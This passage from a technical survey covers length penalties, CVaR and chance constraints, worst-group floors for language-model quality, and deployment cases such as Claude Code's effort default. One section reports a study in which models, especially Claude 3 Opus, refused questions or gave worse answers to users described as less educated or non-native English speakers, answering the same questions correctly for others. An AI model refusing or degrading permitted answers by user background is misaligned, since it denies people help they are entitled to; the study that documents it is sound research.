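In *Just Enough Thinking*, Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a penalty per token that they multiplied by the model's solve rate on each prompt. If no response was correct, they multiplied it by 1/K, where K is the number of attempts. With 16 attempts, the penalty per token is 16 times as large for a prompt the model always solves as for one it solves once. Training cut the model's token use by about half. The model then used 5.35 times as many tokens on the hardest 30% of problems as on the easiest 30%, up from 2.41 times before training.

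That ratio measures how the model divides its tokens between problems, which doesn't by itself show that hard problems get better answers. Xiang and colleagues also compared their model with published ones that other teams had trained on different data. One of those, trained with a fixed penalty on correct responses only, had a ratio of 4.57, so scaling by solve rate isn't the only way to get a model to use many more tokens on hard problems.

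Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) report the best-controlled test in *Apriel-Reasoner*. They trained a 15-billion-parameter model twice with the same data and algorithm, changing only the length penalty. In the uniform version, the penalty starts at 14,000 tokens and rises to 1 point at the 16,000-token limit, so a correct response of 15,000 tokens scores 0.5 instead of 1. In the scaled version, the penalty on a correct response is multiplied by the model's solve rate on that problem. If the model solved the problem in one of eight attempts, the same response scores 0.94. Wrong responses receive the full penalty in both versions.

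Before this training, the model scored 73.3% on AIME 2025 with an average of 16,600 tokens. The uniform version scored 71.7% with 11,100 tokens, and the scaled version scored 78.3% with 11,300. The two penalties used almost the same number of tokens but distributed them differently, which makes this comparison more informative than most in the table above. In five of that table's six rows, the selective method left AIME responses longer than the uniform penalty did, so some of its advantage there may come from shortening less overall.

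Pardinas and colleagues also grouped the 30 AIME problems by how often the uniform version solved them. With the scaled penalty, accuracy rose from 10% to 22% on the six hardest problems and fell from 96% to 94% on the 19 easiest. Average accuracy on the five problems in between rose from 54% to 86%, which accounts for most of the overall gain.

This grouping favours the scaled version on the hardest problems. A problem may be in the hardest group partly because the uniform version happened to do badly on it, and another model would then tend to do better even if its penalty were no better. For the same reason, the scaled version would look slightly worse on the easiest group. The grouping doesn't affect the overall difference of 6.6 points, but that difference comes from only 30 problems.

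Wei and colleagues use a different adjustment. Their method, LEAD, gives each prompt q a target length L equal to the average length of the model's correct responses to it. A response of length ℓ receives a length reward of:

max(−1, 1 − |ℓ − L| / L)

The reward falls if a response is too long or too short. If the model produces no correct response to a prompt, the target becomes the maximum length, which encourages longer reasoning. LEAD also reduces the weight on length during training, from 0.5 to about 0.07 in one run.

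With LEAD, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 44.7% on AIME 2024, recovering 7 of the 16 points lost with the fixed length reward. It scored 92.3% on MATH, recovering about 3 of the 4.6 points lost. LEAD more than recovered the loss on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose AIME accuracy was 29.3% before training, 23.7% with the fixed reward and 35.0% with LEAD.

Wei and colleagues also measured how closely response length followed difficulty on 1,275 problems. For the smaller model, the rank correlation was 0.71 before training, 0.67 with LEAD and 0.53 with the method that flattened the differences most. On the hardest fifth of the problems, LEAD used 1,540 to 3,540 more tokens per response than the four comparison methods. On the problems that the original model always solved, it used 850 to 1,510 more.

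ICR shortens responses without a length penalty. In each group of responses, it adds an extra push towards the shortest correct one. A prompt with no correct response gets no extra push, so the method never directly rewards a shorter wrong response. On Qwen3-4B, it cut the average AIME response from 8,636 tokens to 6,588 while raising accuracy by 5 points.

*CODA* also rewards length on hard prompts. It raises the reward for long correct responses when the solve rate is below 25% and reduces it when the rate is above 75%. Wrong responses score zero. In a variant that also rewarded long wrong responses to hard prompts, the model wrote much more without becoming more accurate, which suggests that extra tokens on hard prompts are useful only if the training also rewards correct answers.

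A length penalty that is lighter on hard prompts can still reduce accuracy on them. The *CODA* experiments include another method of this kind, adaptive self-recovery reasoning. On the 8B model, it lowered AIME 2025 accuracy from 22.1% to 18.8%, a larger drop than the uniform penalty caused, and shortened AIME responses by about a fifth on average.

### Shortening without a large loss on hard problems

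Some methods shorten reasoning substantially while hard problems lose little. In *ConPress*, Deng, Liang and colleagues (2026) observed that models reason more briefly about each question when a prompt contains several. Even adding "1+1=?" after a problem shortened the reasoning on it by 43% in one model and 49% in another. They gave a model prompts with three questions and kept the shortest correct reasoning for each. They then trained the same model to reproduce that reasoning when given the question alone.

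For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, this cut token use by 60% on MATH500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, and by a third on AIME 2025. Accuracy rose slightly on MATH500, from 95.6% to 96.0%, and fell on AIME from 72.5% to 70.1%. The AIME drop is about six fewer correct answers out of 240 (eight for each of 30 problems). For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, token use fell by 45% on MATH500 and 18% on AIME, and AIME accuracy was almost unchanged, at 37.5% compared with 37.9%. Deng and colleagues also found that token use fell more on the easier of MATH500's five difficulty levels, while accuracy stayed largely stable at every level.

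The filter for correct answers probably explains much of this. If brief reasoning fails on a problem, the training set contains no brief example for it, so the model learns to shorten its reasoning mainly where that works. Without the filter, the same kind of brevity greatly reduced accuracy. With three test questions in one prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by about 31 points on MATH500 and 32 on GSM8K, the easier benchmark. Suppressing the reasoning altogether had a less even effect, lowering accuracy by 12 points on MATH500 and 3 on GSM8K.

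A mild length penalty can also be nearly harmless. In *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with an ordinary length penalty as a baseline. Responses became 37% shorter on GSM8K and 8% shorter on AIME 2024. Accuracy on AIME went from 50.6% to 50.2%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

Their own method encourages the model to keep trying varied approaches on questions where its accuracy is below average. It applies a length penalty to a question only when the model is doing better on it than in the past. One version shortened AIME responses by 34% and scored 53.8%. So neither uniform pressure to shorten responses nor strong compression necessarily harms performance on hard problems.

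Extra reasoning also affects different "hard" prompts differently. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) sorts questions from GSM8K and MATH500 by how often three Qwen3 models answered them correctly. On questions with success rates between 25% and 75%, responses of about the usual length were more accurate than much shorter or longer ones. Length made little difference on easier and harder questions.

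This pattern is partly arithmetic, because accuracy has little room to vary on a question that a model almost always gets wrong. The comparison also uses natural differences in length, which may have different causes from the differences a length penalty creates. Even so, the pattern fits the results of Pardinas and colleagues, whose largest gains were on five problems of middling difficulty, and Bae's calculation that tasks with intermediate chances of success should get the most attempts. The prompts most exposed to a length penalty may be those that a model can solve with enough reasoning but doesn't solve reliably.

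### Defaults in deployed products

Developers of deployed products also trade quality against computing time, but publish less about the results. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an effort setting that controls how long the model reasons. In February 2026, Anthropic set the default to high for Claude Opus 4.6. Some users then found that the model occasionally reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen.

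According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic found in its tests that medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency for the majority of tasks". Medium effort also avoided occasional very long waits and helped users stay within their usage limits. Anthropic made it the default in Claude Code on March 4.

Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to see and change, but most users stayed on medium. On April 7, after users said they would rather start with more intelligence and choose lower effort for simple tasks, the company restored high effort as the default and called the earlier change the wrong trade-off.

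This case shows that users can reject a tradeoff that looks good in a company's own tests. The slight average loss may have come from a large loss on a few tasks. But Anthropic gave no breakdown by difficulty, and people who complain aren't a random sample of users. A small loss on every task could have led to the same complaints. High effort had also served some requests badly by making users wait a long time, so the change may have replaced one kind of uneven service with another.

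Two other changes affected Claude Code in the same weeks. From March 26 to April 10, a bug repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. From April 16 to April 20, an instruction limited the model's final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. Each change reached different users at different times, and together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic's evaluations and internal use did not at first reproduce the problems users reported. That covers all three changes, so it isn't evidence that the tests missed the effect of lower effort in particular.

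The brevity instruction is a clearer example of a loss that tests missed. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks and saw no decline on the evaluations it had chosen. When the company later used a broader set, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It removed the instruction and promised broader tests and gradual releases for any change that might reduce intelligence. A quality constraint, whether average or per-prompt, can protect only the kinds of task that the operator measures.

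In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically routing questions to reasoning models for users on ChatGPT's free and low-price plans. Previously, the router could send a hard question to a reasoning model without the user having to choose one. The change depended on the user's plan instead of the prompt, but any loss fell only on questions that the router would have sent to a reasoning model.

This follows from how a router works and doesn't measure what users lost. The loss depends on how often the router chose a reasoning model, how much better that model's answers were, and how often users selected one themselves. The router could also have sent some questions to a reasoning model unnecessarily, and for those a faster answer may have been better.

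### The same question from different users

Users can get unequal answers even when their questions are equally hard. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short description of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, varying the user's education, fluency in English and country of origin. The questions included 817 from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The researchers compared the same models' answers with and without a description.

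"LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users" tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. On TruthfulQA, all three were significantly less accurate for users described as less educated or as non-native speakers of English. The effects were weaker on SciQ, where Claude's accuracy fell significantly for less educated users, Llama's fell clearly only for less educated users who were also non-native speakers, and GPT-4's small declines were not significant. Overall, accuracy dropped most for users described as both less educated and non-native speakers.

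Country of origin mattered less when the users were highly educated. Among these users, GPT-4 and Llama showed essentially no difference between those from the United States, Iran and China. Claude did worse for Iranian users on both sets of questions but better than its baseline for Chinese users.

Refusal rates differed between models. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from users described as less educated, non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when the prompt did not describe the user. GPT-4 and Llama refused such users no more often than users with no description. Claude sometimes told users that a subject was too technical for someone of their background, although it answered the same question correctly for others. It also declined to answer some less educated users from Iran or Russia on topics including nuclear power and female health.

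Every user asked the same questions, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap here, though it might in the length experiments. When a model answered a question correctly for one user but refused to answer it for another, the answer was within its ability. A per-prompt floor could in principle catch such a failure, since the description is part of the prompt, and so could a floor for each group of users.

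Poole-Dayan and colleagues did not test what in the models' training caused the gap. They suggest that the training data may contain biases against non-native speakers, and that human raters may have rewarded answers that matched their own mistaken beliefs or refusals that avoided misinforming someone. Nothing in the experiment links the gap to an attempt to reduce costs.

The setting was also artificial. People rarely introduce themselves with a short biography before asking a science question, and a language model wrote most of the biographies, some of which were caricatures. That may have exaggerated the effect. The researchers argue that the method still matters for products that store details about their users, because those details can enter later prompts.

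Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the study at AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026, but the models it tested date from 2024 or earlier. Developers have since changed their models and training methods, so the refusal rates can't be used to infer how current models behave. The study does show that an average may barely reflect such a gap. If less educated, non-native speakers sent 5% of requests, Claude's extra refusals would have lowered the overall share of questions answered by about 0.4 percentage points.

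## Limiting how many cases fall short and how badly: chance constraints and CVaR

An average can hide poor results in a minority of cases, so a designer may prefer to constrain those cases directly. A chance constraint limits the share of cases that fall short, while a floor on CVaR limits how low the average quality of the worst cases can be. For either constraint, the designer has to decide whether the cases are different prompts, which protects people who send hard requests, or different responses to the same prompt, which protects people from getting a bad answer by chance.

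### Limiting the share of prompts that fall short

A chance constraint over prompts has the form

P(Q(x) < t) ≤ δ

where Q(x) is the average quality of the policy's responses to prompt x, t is the threshold, and δ is the share of prompts that may fall below it. In the worked example, short answers score 0.90 on the 90% of prompts that are easy and 0.20 on the 10% that are hard. Take t = 0.75, and suppose that each prompt always gets the same kind of answer.

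If δ is 10%, short answers to every prompt meet the constraint. Every hard prompt stays at 0.20, and the cost is 1 per prompt, the lowest possible. If δ is 5%, half of the hard prompts need thorough answers, and the cost rises to 3.0. This is only 0.2 more than the cost under an average floor of 0.86, which improved easy prompts and left every hard one at 0.20. Those improvements don't help meet the chance constraint, because easy prompts are already above the threshold.

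A chance constraint depends only on whether each prompt meets the threshold, not on how far it falls short. A prompt with a quality of 0.74 counts the same as one with a quality of zero, so the policy that minimizes cost uses the lowest-cost answer on the prompts it will fail. Suppose the policy could also return an empty answer, with a quality of zero and no cost. Under the 5% limit, it would do so for the half of the hard prompts that it is allowed to fail, and the total cost would fall from 3.0 to 2.95.

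The constraint also doesn't determine who gets the bad answers. Here the policy meets the 5% limit with a failure rate of 50% on hard prompts and zero on easy ones, so users don't all face the same one-in-twenty risk. If answering some hard prompts well adds more to the objective being minimized than answering others, the optimal policy always fails on the prompts that would add the most.

This constraint is also hard to train against. Training changes a policy in small steps, guided by a gradient, which measures how a small change in the policy affects the objective. But raising the score on a hard prompt from 0.20 to 0.21 doesn't change the share of prompts below 0.75, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction for improvement.

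The constraint isn't convex either. Suppose policy A gives thorough answers to half of the hard prompts and policy B to the other half, so each fails 5% of prompts. A policy that picks A or B at random for each request gives every hard prompt a thorough answer half the time, for an average of 0.50. All the hard prompts are then below 0.75, so the mixed policy fails 10% of prompts even though A and B are both acceptable.

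Both problems disappear if the designer limits the share of individual answers below 0.75 instead of the share of prompts. The share of bad answers is the average of a score that is 1 for a bad answer and 0 for any other, so standard reinforcement learning can reduce it by making bad answers less likely. The blend of A and B gives a bad answer 5% of the time, just as A and B do. But the score doesn't change when a bad answer improves and is still below 0.75, so a model that never produces a passing answer to a prompt learns nothing from that prompt.

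Despite these faults, a chance constraint has the clear advantage of requiring only a judgment about whether each answer is good enough. CVaR averages scores from different prompts, so, like an average floor, it requires a unit of quality to mean the same thing on every prompt. A limit such as "at most 5% unusable answers" is also easier for outsiders to understand and check.

### Limiting the share of bad answers to one prompt

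A designer can apply a chance constraint to each prompt separately:

P(q(x, y) < t given x) ≤ ε for every prompt x

Here the prompt is fixed and only the response varies. With ε at 10% in the worked example, every hard prompt must get a thorough answer nine times in ten, at a cost of 4.6 per prompt. When the same 10% applied across prompts, the cost was 1 and the policy could neglect hard prompts completely.

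Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, applies a constraint of this form while the model is in use, without retraining it. A failure here is a hallucination (a fluent but false answer) or another invalid response, as judged by an automatic verifier. The system samples responses to the prompt one at a time and tracks the share that fail. After n responses, it adds and subtracts a margin of error:

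r = √( ln(2 log₂(2n) / κ) / 2n )

where κ is the permitted chance of a wrong verdict. If the observed failure rate plus r is at most ε, the system declares the prompt feasible and returns one further response from the model. If the rate minus r is above ε, it declares the prompt infeasible and returns nothing. It also returns nothing if it reaches a maximum number of samples without a verdict.

Mohandas states that, with probability at least 1 − κ, a prompt the system declares feasible has a true failure rate of at most ε, and one it declares infeasible has a higher rate. The system may stop as soon as it has enough evidence. This guarantee requires the responses to be independent, which very low randomness or shared caches can prevent. It covers only failures that the verifier detects.

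Rejecting the model's low-confidence answers gives no such guarantee. Mohandas gives the example of a model that hallucinates 10% of the time and is equally confident in its true and false answers. Any confidence threshold then accepts either none of its answers or all of them, including the 10% that are false.

In the experiments, Llama 3.3 70B answered short factual questions with ε set at 40%, κ at 5% and a maximum of 40 samples. The system declared all the easy questions feasible, after 9.3 samples on average. It declared half the medium questions feasible and the other half infeasible. The hard questions were underspecified or unanswerable, such as questions about future events, and it declared all of them infeasible after an average of 6.1 samples. None of the answers it returned failed the verifier. Two common methods, one based on confidence and the other on agreement between samples,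 accepted answers to nearly every question and often failed on the hard ones.

These sample counts don't fit the stated rule. The formula requires 17 samples to show that the failure rate is at most 40%, even if no response fails, and seven to show that the rate is higher, even if every response fails. Either the experiments used a looser rule or the averages are wrong, so the results don't confirm the guarantee.

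The method is also less suited to ensuring helpfulness than to limiting hallucination, because declining to answer avoids a false statement but doesn't help the user. Declining was reasonable for the hard questions in this test, since many had no correct answer. But the system would also decline a question that the model usually gets wrong in a short answer but could get right in a longer one. An operator could instead use the verdict to decide when to send a prompt to a stronger model.

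The number of samples is another obstacle, because 40% is a very permissive limit and stricter ones need far more samples. By the same formula, showing that the failure rate is at most 10% takes at least 296 samples without a failure, and 5% takes about 1,200. An operator trying to reduce serving costs can't afford that for each request.

### The average of the worst cases

CVaR depends on how far the worst cases fall short as well as how many there are. The designer chooses the tail share, α, which is the share of cases to average.

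Finding the worst cases normally means sorting them all, which is awkward during training. The mathematicians R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev found a formula that avoids this, and Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use it to train language models:

CVaR_α(Z) = max over η of { η − (1/α) · E[(η − Z)₊] }

Z is the quality of a case and η is a trial cut-off. The shortfall (η − Z)₊ is how far a case falls below the cut-off, or zero if the case is above it. The formula divides the average shortfall over all cases by α, because only a share α of cases belongs in the tail, and subtracts the result from η.

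Raising η slightly increases the first term by the same amount. It also increases the shortfall of every case below η, so the second term grows by that amount times the share of cases below η, divided by α. The two effects balance when that share equals α, so the best η is the boundary of the tail.

With short answers everywhere in the worked example, the worst 20% of prompts are the hard ones at 0.20 and an equal number of easy ones at 0.90, so their average is 0.55. The formula gives the same value at the best cut-off, 0.90, where the average shortfall over all prompts is 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.07 and 0.90 − 0.07/0.2 = 0.55. A cut-off of 0.50 or 0.95 gives only 0.35.

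The formula also shows how a CVaR floor changes the policy. Under an average floor, a unit of quality is worth the same multiplier, λ, on every prompt. Under a CVaR floor with multiplier μ, it is worth μ/α on prompts below the cut-off and nothing on prompts above it. In the worked example with a tail share of 10%, easy prompts are above the cut-off, so it no longer matters that their quality is slightly easier to raise.

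### CVaR in place of a chance constraint

If the worst 5% of cases average at least 0.75, then at most 5% of cases can be below 0.75. If more were, the entire worst 5% would be below 0.75, and so would their average. A CVaR floor therefore guarantees the corresponding chance constraint, and a designer can train with the CVaR floor instead when the chance constraint is hard to use. The optimization researchers Arkadi Nemirovski and Alexander Shapiro analysed this substitution.

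The algebra explains why CVaR is easier to train against. Choose a cut-off η above the threshold t and compute this ratio for every case:

(η − Z)₊ / (η − t)

The ratio is above 1 for any case below t and at least zero for every other case, so its average is at least the share of cases below t. If the average ratio is at most α, the share of failures is too. Rearranging that condition gives

η − (1/α) · E[(η − Z)₊] ≥ t

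which is the CVaR floor for that choice of η. The substitution thus replaces the step in the chance constraint with a slope. Raising a hard prompt from 0.20 to 0.21 now reduces the shortfall, so training gets a useful signal. The constraint is also convex if the designer may choose any policy, because blending two policies that meet the floor produces another that meets it. As with an average floor, this no longer holds when the policy has to be a neural network.

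A CVaR constraint is stricter than the chance constraint, so it costs more. In the worked example, keeping at most 5% of prompts below 0.75 costs 3.0. A CVaR floor of 0.75 on the worst 5% costs 4.83 and leaves only about 0.4% of prompts below the threshold. Much of the extra money is wasted if the designer only cares about the share of failures, but some of it is well spent if very bad answers are worse than slightly bad ones.

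### How the tail share dilutes the floor

The effect of a CVaR floor depends heavily on the size of the tail. The table shows the optimal way to meet a floor of 0.75 in the worked example, again with one kind of answer per prompt.

| Tail share | Hard prompts that get thorough answers | Cost per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 4.83 |
| 10% | 92% (eleven twelfths) | 4.67 |
| 20% | 67% (two thirds) | 3.67 |
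| 30% | 42% | 2.67 |
| 47% or more | none | 1.00 |

With a tail share of 10%, the tail is exactly the hard prompts, which must average 0.75. With 20%, half of the tail is easy prompts at 0.90, so the hard ones need to average only 0.60. The easy prompts offset the hard ones inside the tail, just as they do under an average floor. At 47%, the tail contains enough easy prompts to meet the floor without any thorough answers.

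Thorough answers to some hard prompts can also offset less helpful answers to others. With a tail share of 10%, the policy can answer eleven twelfths of the hard prompts thoroughly and leave the rest at 0.20, or it can answer every hard prompt thoroughly eleven times in twelve. Both options have a cost of 4.67 and the same CVaR, but only the second gives every hard prompt an average of 0.75.

A designer therefore needs to know roughly what share of traffic is hard, and that share can change. If hard prompts fell from 10% of traffic to 5%, half of a 10% tail would again be easy prompts, and a third of the hard ones could stay at 0.20. Liu and colleagues know of no generally accepted procedure for choosing the tail share. In energy applications, researchers often test values from 10% down to 1%.

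### Fine-tuning on the worst responses

Researchers have used CVaR to train language models, but so far mostly to reduce harmful or negative text rather than to protect helpfulness while cutting costs. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which ordinarily trains a model to maximize its average reward. In each round, the model answers 128 prompts once each, and the algorithm updates it using only the responses with the lowest rewards.

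Training on only the worst responses from the start could fail, because the model would get few examples of good ones. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore first fine-tune the model on positive or non-toxic text, then gradually narrow training to the worst responses. They use the whole batch for the first 30 rounds. The share they use then falls at a constant rate, reaching its target after 95% of the rounds. For movie reviews the target was 40%, so the number of responses used fell from 128 to 52 over about 155 rounds. For online comments the target was 20%, or 26 responses.

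They tested the method on three tasks, using the small model GPT-2. In one, the model received the beginning of a movie review and had to complete it positively. In the others, it had to continue Wikipedia comments or web text without being toxic. The table gives average rewards (higher is better) on the test prompts with the most negative or toxic openings.

| Task | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse version |
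|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Wikipedia comments | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Web text | 2.56 | 2.83 |

These are averages of three training runs. On movie reviews, the runs varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51, so the size of that gain is uncertain. The gains on the other two tasks are small, but they are large compared with the variation between runs. The test selects prompts by how bad their openings are and then averages the rewards of the responses, so it shows that the model handles difficult openings better on average but not whether its worst responses have improved.

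The average reward over all prompts did not fall. In single runs, it rose from 4.29 to 4.58 on web text and, with the larger 6-billion-parameter GPT-J model, from 1.01 to 1.24 on movie reviews. This is surprising because ordinary RLHF trains directly for average reward, so it should achieve the higher average if both methods reach their best policy under the same penalty for changing the model. The ordinary runs may have stopped short of their best average, or the risk-averse runs may have moved further from the original model.

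Some evidence suggests that the risk-averse models did move further. They had higher perplexity, meaning they assigned lower probability to a fixed set of real, positive text. Perplexity rose from 44.3 to 47.4 for GPT-2 on movie reviews, from 22.1 to 23.0 for GPT-J, and from 147 to 155 on web text. When Chaudhary and colleagues reduced the final tail share on movie reviews from 40% to 20%, average reward rose from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. In these experiments, the method made the models worse at predicting ordinary text but did not lower their average reward.

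### When impossible prompts fill the tail

Ranking all the responses in a batch together mixes differences between prompts with differences between responses to the same prompt. A response can rank among the lowest because the model happened to sample a poor response to an ordinary prompt, because the prompt was hard, or because no response could have scored well. Training can help with the first two causes but not the third.

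If impossible prompts, which score 0.10 whatever the answer, replace some of the easy prompts in the worked example and make up 5% of traffic, then the worst 5% of cases are all impossible prompts. Their average score is 0.10 whether the policy gives thorough answers to all of the hard prompts or to none, so training on those cases does not improve the answers to hard prompts.

If the tail share is 10%, the best possible tail average is 0.45, with half of the tail at 0.10 and half at 0.80, so no policy can meet a floor of 0.75. A method that raises the multiplier whenever the policy misses the floor would keep raising it, and training would sacrifice more and more of the objective for tiny gains in the tail average.

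A chance constraint handles this case better. With a 5% limit, the policy can leave the impossible prompts below the threshold, but because they use up the whole allowance, it has to bring every hard prompt above it. This works only because the limit happens to match the share of impossible prompts. If they made up 6% of traffic, no policy could meet the limit, and if they made up 1%, the policy could leave some hard prompts below the threshold too.

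The experiments by Chaudhary and colleagues don't test for this problem, because a model can continue almost any negative opening in a positive or harmless way. But in mathematics or programming, a model may fail some tasks on every attempt, and ranking responses together would fill part of each batch with those failures. All the responses to such a task score about the same, so the model learns little from them.

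### A tail within each prompt

A designer can avoid this crowding by computing a separate tail for each prompt. The policy answers each prompt several times, and CVaR is the average score of the worst fraction of those responses. Responses to an impossible prompt then fill only that prompt's tail and can't displace responses to other prompts.

This also changes what the constraint protects. Suppose answers score either 0 or 1, and two services are each right 90% of the time. One answers each prompt correctly nine times in ten, while the other is always right on 90% of prompts and always wrong on the rest. The table gives the average score of the worst 10% under three ways of forming the tail.

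| Service | All responses together | Prompts ranked by their average quality | Worst responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes wrong on every prompt | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Always wrong on a tenth of prompts | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

Pooling all responses doesn't distinguish the two services, because both get the lowest possible score. Ranking prompts by their average quality identifies the service that always fails on a tenth of prompts. Measuring the tail within each prompt identifies the service that is unreliable on every prompt, but gives a score of 0.90 to the service that always fails on a tenth of them.

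That score is high because the last step averages over prompts, so good responses to most prompts can offset bad responses to the rest. In the worked example, short answers to the same kind of prompt always have the same quality, so a prompt's worst responses are as good as its typical ones, and the within-prompt tails average 0.83, the same as ordinary quality. A floor of 0.75 on that average would be met even with every hard prompt at 0.20. To protect hard prompts, the designer would have to set a floor on each prompt's tail separately.

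Liu and colleagues use the average of within-prompt tails as the training objective for one model that can be adjusted to different tail shares when in use. During training, they draw a tail share for each prompt at random from 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, with no gradual schedule, and feed it to the model through a small set of extra parameters. In each round, the model generates 32 responses to each of eight prompts. A separate small network predicts the cut-off η for each prompt and tail share, and responses below the cut-off lose reward in proportion to their shortfall.

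They compared this adjustable model with models they had trained for a single tail share using the method of Chaudhary and colleagues. For each test prompt, they sampled 64 responses and averaged the lowest scores. The table gives results for a model with 70 million parameters on two tasks, completing movie reviews positively and avoiding harmful answers. Higher scores are better, and the two tasks use different scales.

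| Training | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% | Harm avoidance, worst 20% | Harm avoidance, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tail of 10% | 0.66 | 0.79 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Fixed tail of 50% | 0.45 | 0.84 | 5.75 | 9.10 |
| Fixed tail of 90% | 0.29 | 0.89 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Adjustable | 0.67 | 0.90 | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The score of the worst 80% of responses is close to the full average, so the table roughly shows how protecting the tail affects the average. On reviews, training for the worst 10% instead of the worst 90% raised the score of the worst 20% from 0.29 to 0.66 and lowered the score of the worst 80% from 0.89 to 0.79. On harm avoidance and a third task, avoiding toxic text, it improved both scores. Only reviews showed a trade-off, and even that result is uncertain because the standard deviation of the review scores across five training runs was about 0.25.

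The adjustable model did about as well as the best fixed model at each tail share. Results for Llama 3.1 8B on harm avoidance were similar. The requested tail share affected the model's behaviour. When Liu and colleagues raised it from 16% to 46%, the harm-avoidance score for the worst 20% of answers fell from 8.55 to 6.12.

The comparison may favor Liu and colleagues' method. Their test takes the tail within each prompt, which matches their method's training better than the earlier method's. They describe the earlier method as also using a tail within each prompt, but its algorithm ranks responses from different prompts together. Their method scored higher in most comparisons at the same tail share, and they suggest that their way of optimizing CVaR works better than selecting the lowest responses. Some of the advantage may instead come from training on a different tail.

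### Learning from few bad cases

A small tail leaves little data to learn from. At a tail share of 20%, Chaudhary and colleagues' method uses 26 of the 128 responses in a batch, and at 1% it would use two. With 32 responses per prompt, a within-prompt tail of 10% contains about three responses. A tail of 1% would contain fewer than one on average, so most prompts would contribute no tail responses in a given round.

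Estimates also become noisier as α shrinks, because the CVaR formula divides by α. Liu and colleagues' upper bound on the mean squared error of the gradient for the cut-off grows as 1/α², so going from the worst 10% to the worst 1% makes the bound 100 times as large. In practice, the increase in error can be smaller. Once the cut-off is accurate, a fraction of about α of the responses falls below it, and sampling noise grows only as about 1/α. Even then, the 1% tail needs about ten times as many responses as the 10% tail for the same precision.

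Sampling more responses to each prompt reduces only part of the error. The bound also has a term that depends on the number of prompts in the batch, because a few prompts may not represent the rest. Estimating a tail within each prompt takes several responses per prompt, so the same number of responses covers fewer prompts. Liu and colleagues generate 256 responses in each round from eight prompts, whereas a pooled method could use 256 prompts with one response each.

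Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that reinforcement learning directly reduces the probability of a bad response only when the model produces it during training. This happens less often as training succeeds. A failure that occurs once in a million responses would almost never appear in training, but a service that handles billions of requests would produce it thousands of times.

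Their method, RePULSe, trains a second model to look for bad responses that the main model might still give, favouring those with low reward and relatively high probability under the main model. It then trains the main model to give these responses less often, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. The second model continues to train so that it can keep finding the main model's remaining failures as they change.

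Zhao and colleagues first tried this on a very small problem, in which a model continued the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens. The output was short enough for them to calculate the exact probability that it contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first, then only slightly. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward. RePULSe's search roughly doubles the computation per update, so they compared the methods with equal numbers of samples, which gave RePULSe half as many updates.

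A method like this might help with rare failures on prompts that the model usually answers well. It is less promising for hard prompts on which nearly every response is bad, because lowering the probability of one response raises the probability of others, most of which are also bad. The model also has to find a good response, which may require a longer answer or a more capable model.

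## Protecting the worst-served group

An operator who knows something about each prompt, such as its language or the product it came from, can set a requirement for every group of users or requests. Write Q_g for the average quality of the prompts in group g. A worst-group floor adds one constraint per group to the basic problem:

minimize E[c(x, y)], subject to Q_g ≥ b for every group g

A worst-group objective instead makes the lowest group average as high as possible:

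maximize min over g of Q_g

The floor requires no further improvement once every group reaches b, but the objective still favours the worst-served group, however good its answers have become.

Suppose that in the worked example 90% of traffic is in language A and 10% in language B, and that each language accounts for half of the hard prompts. Half of B's prompts are then hard, compared with about 6% of A's. The table shows the most efficient way to meet each requirement.

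| Requirement | Quality, A | Quality, B | Hard prompts that get thorough answers | Cost per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.55 | none | 1.00 |
| Average floor of 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.57 | none | 2.80 |
| Floor of 0.82 for each language | 0.86 | 0.82 | 82% of B's, none of A's | 2.78 |
| Highest possible minimum | 0.875 | 0.875 | all of B's, none of A's | 3.90 |

The average floor and the worst-group floor require almost the same sacrifice, but only the worst-group floor helps speakers of B. Raising the minimum as high as possible requires a 40% larger sacrifice and increases B's average by another 0.055.

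Under a worst-group floor, each group has its own multiplier μ_g. If the group makes up a share p_g of traffic, a unit of quality on any of its prompts has weight μ_g/p_g, which is zero if the group is already above the floor. In the example, the weight is about 67 in language B and zero in language A. All prompts within a group have the same weight, so good answers to easy prompts can still make up for poor answers to hard ones. The policy gives thorough answers to all of B's easy prompts before it improves its answers to any of the hard ones.

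### Group DRO

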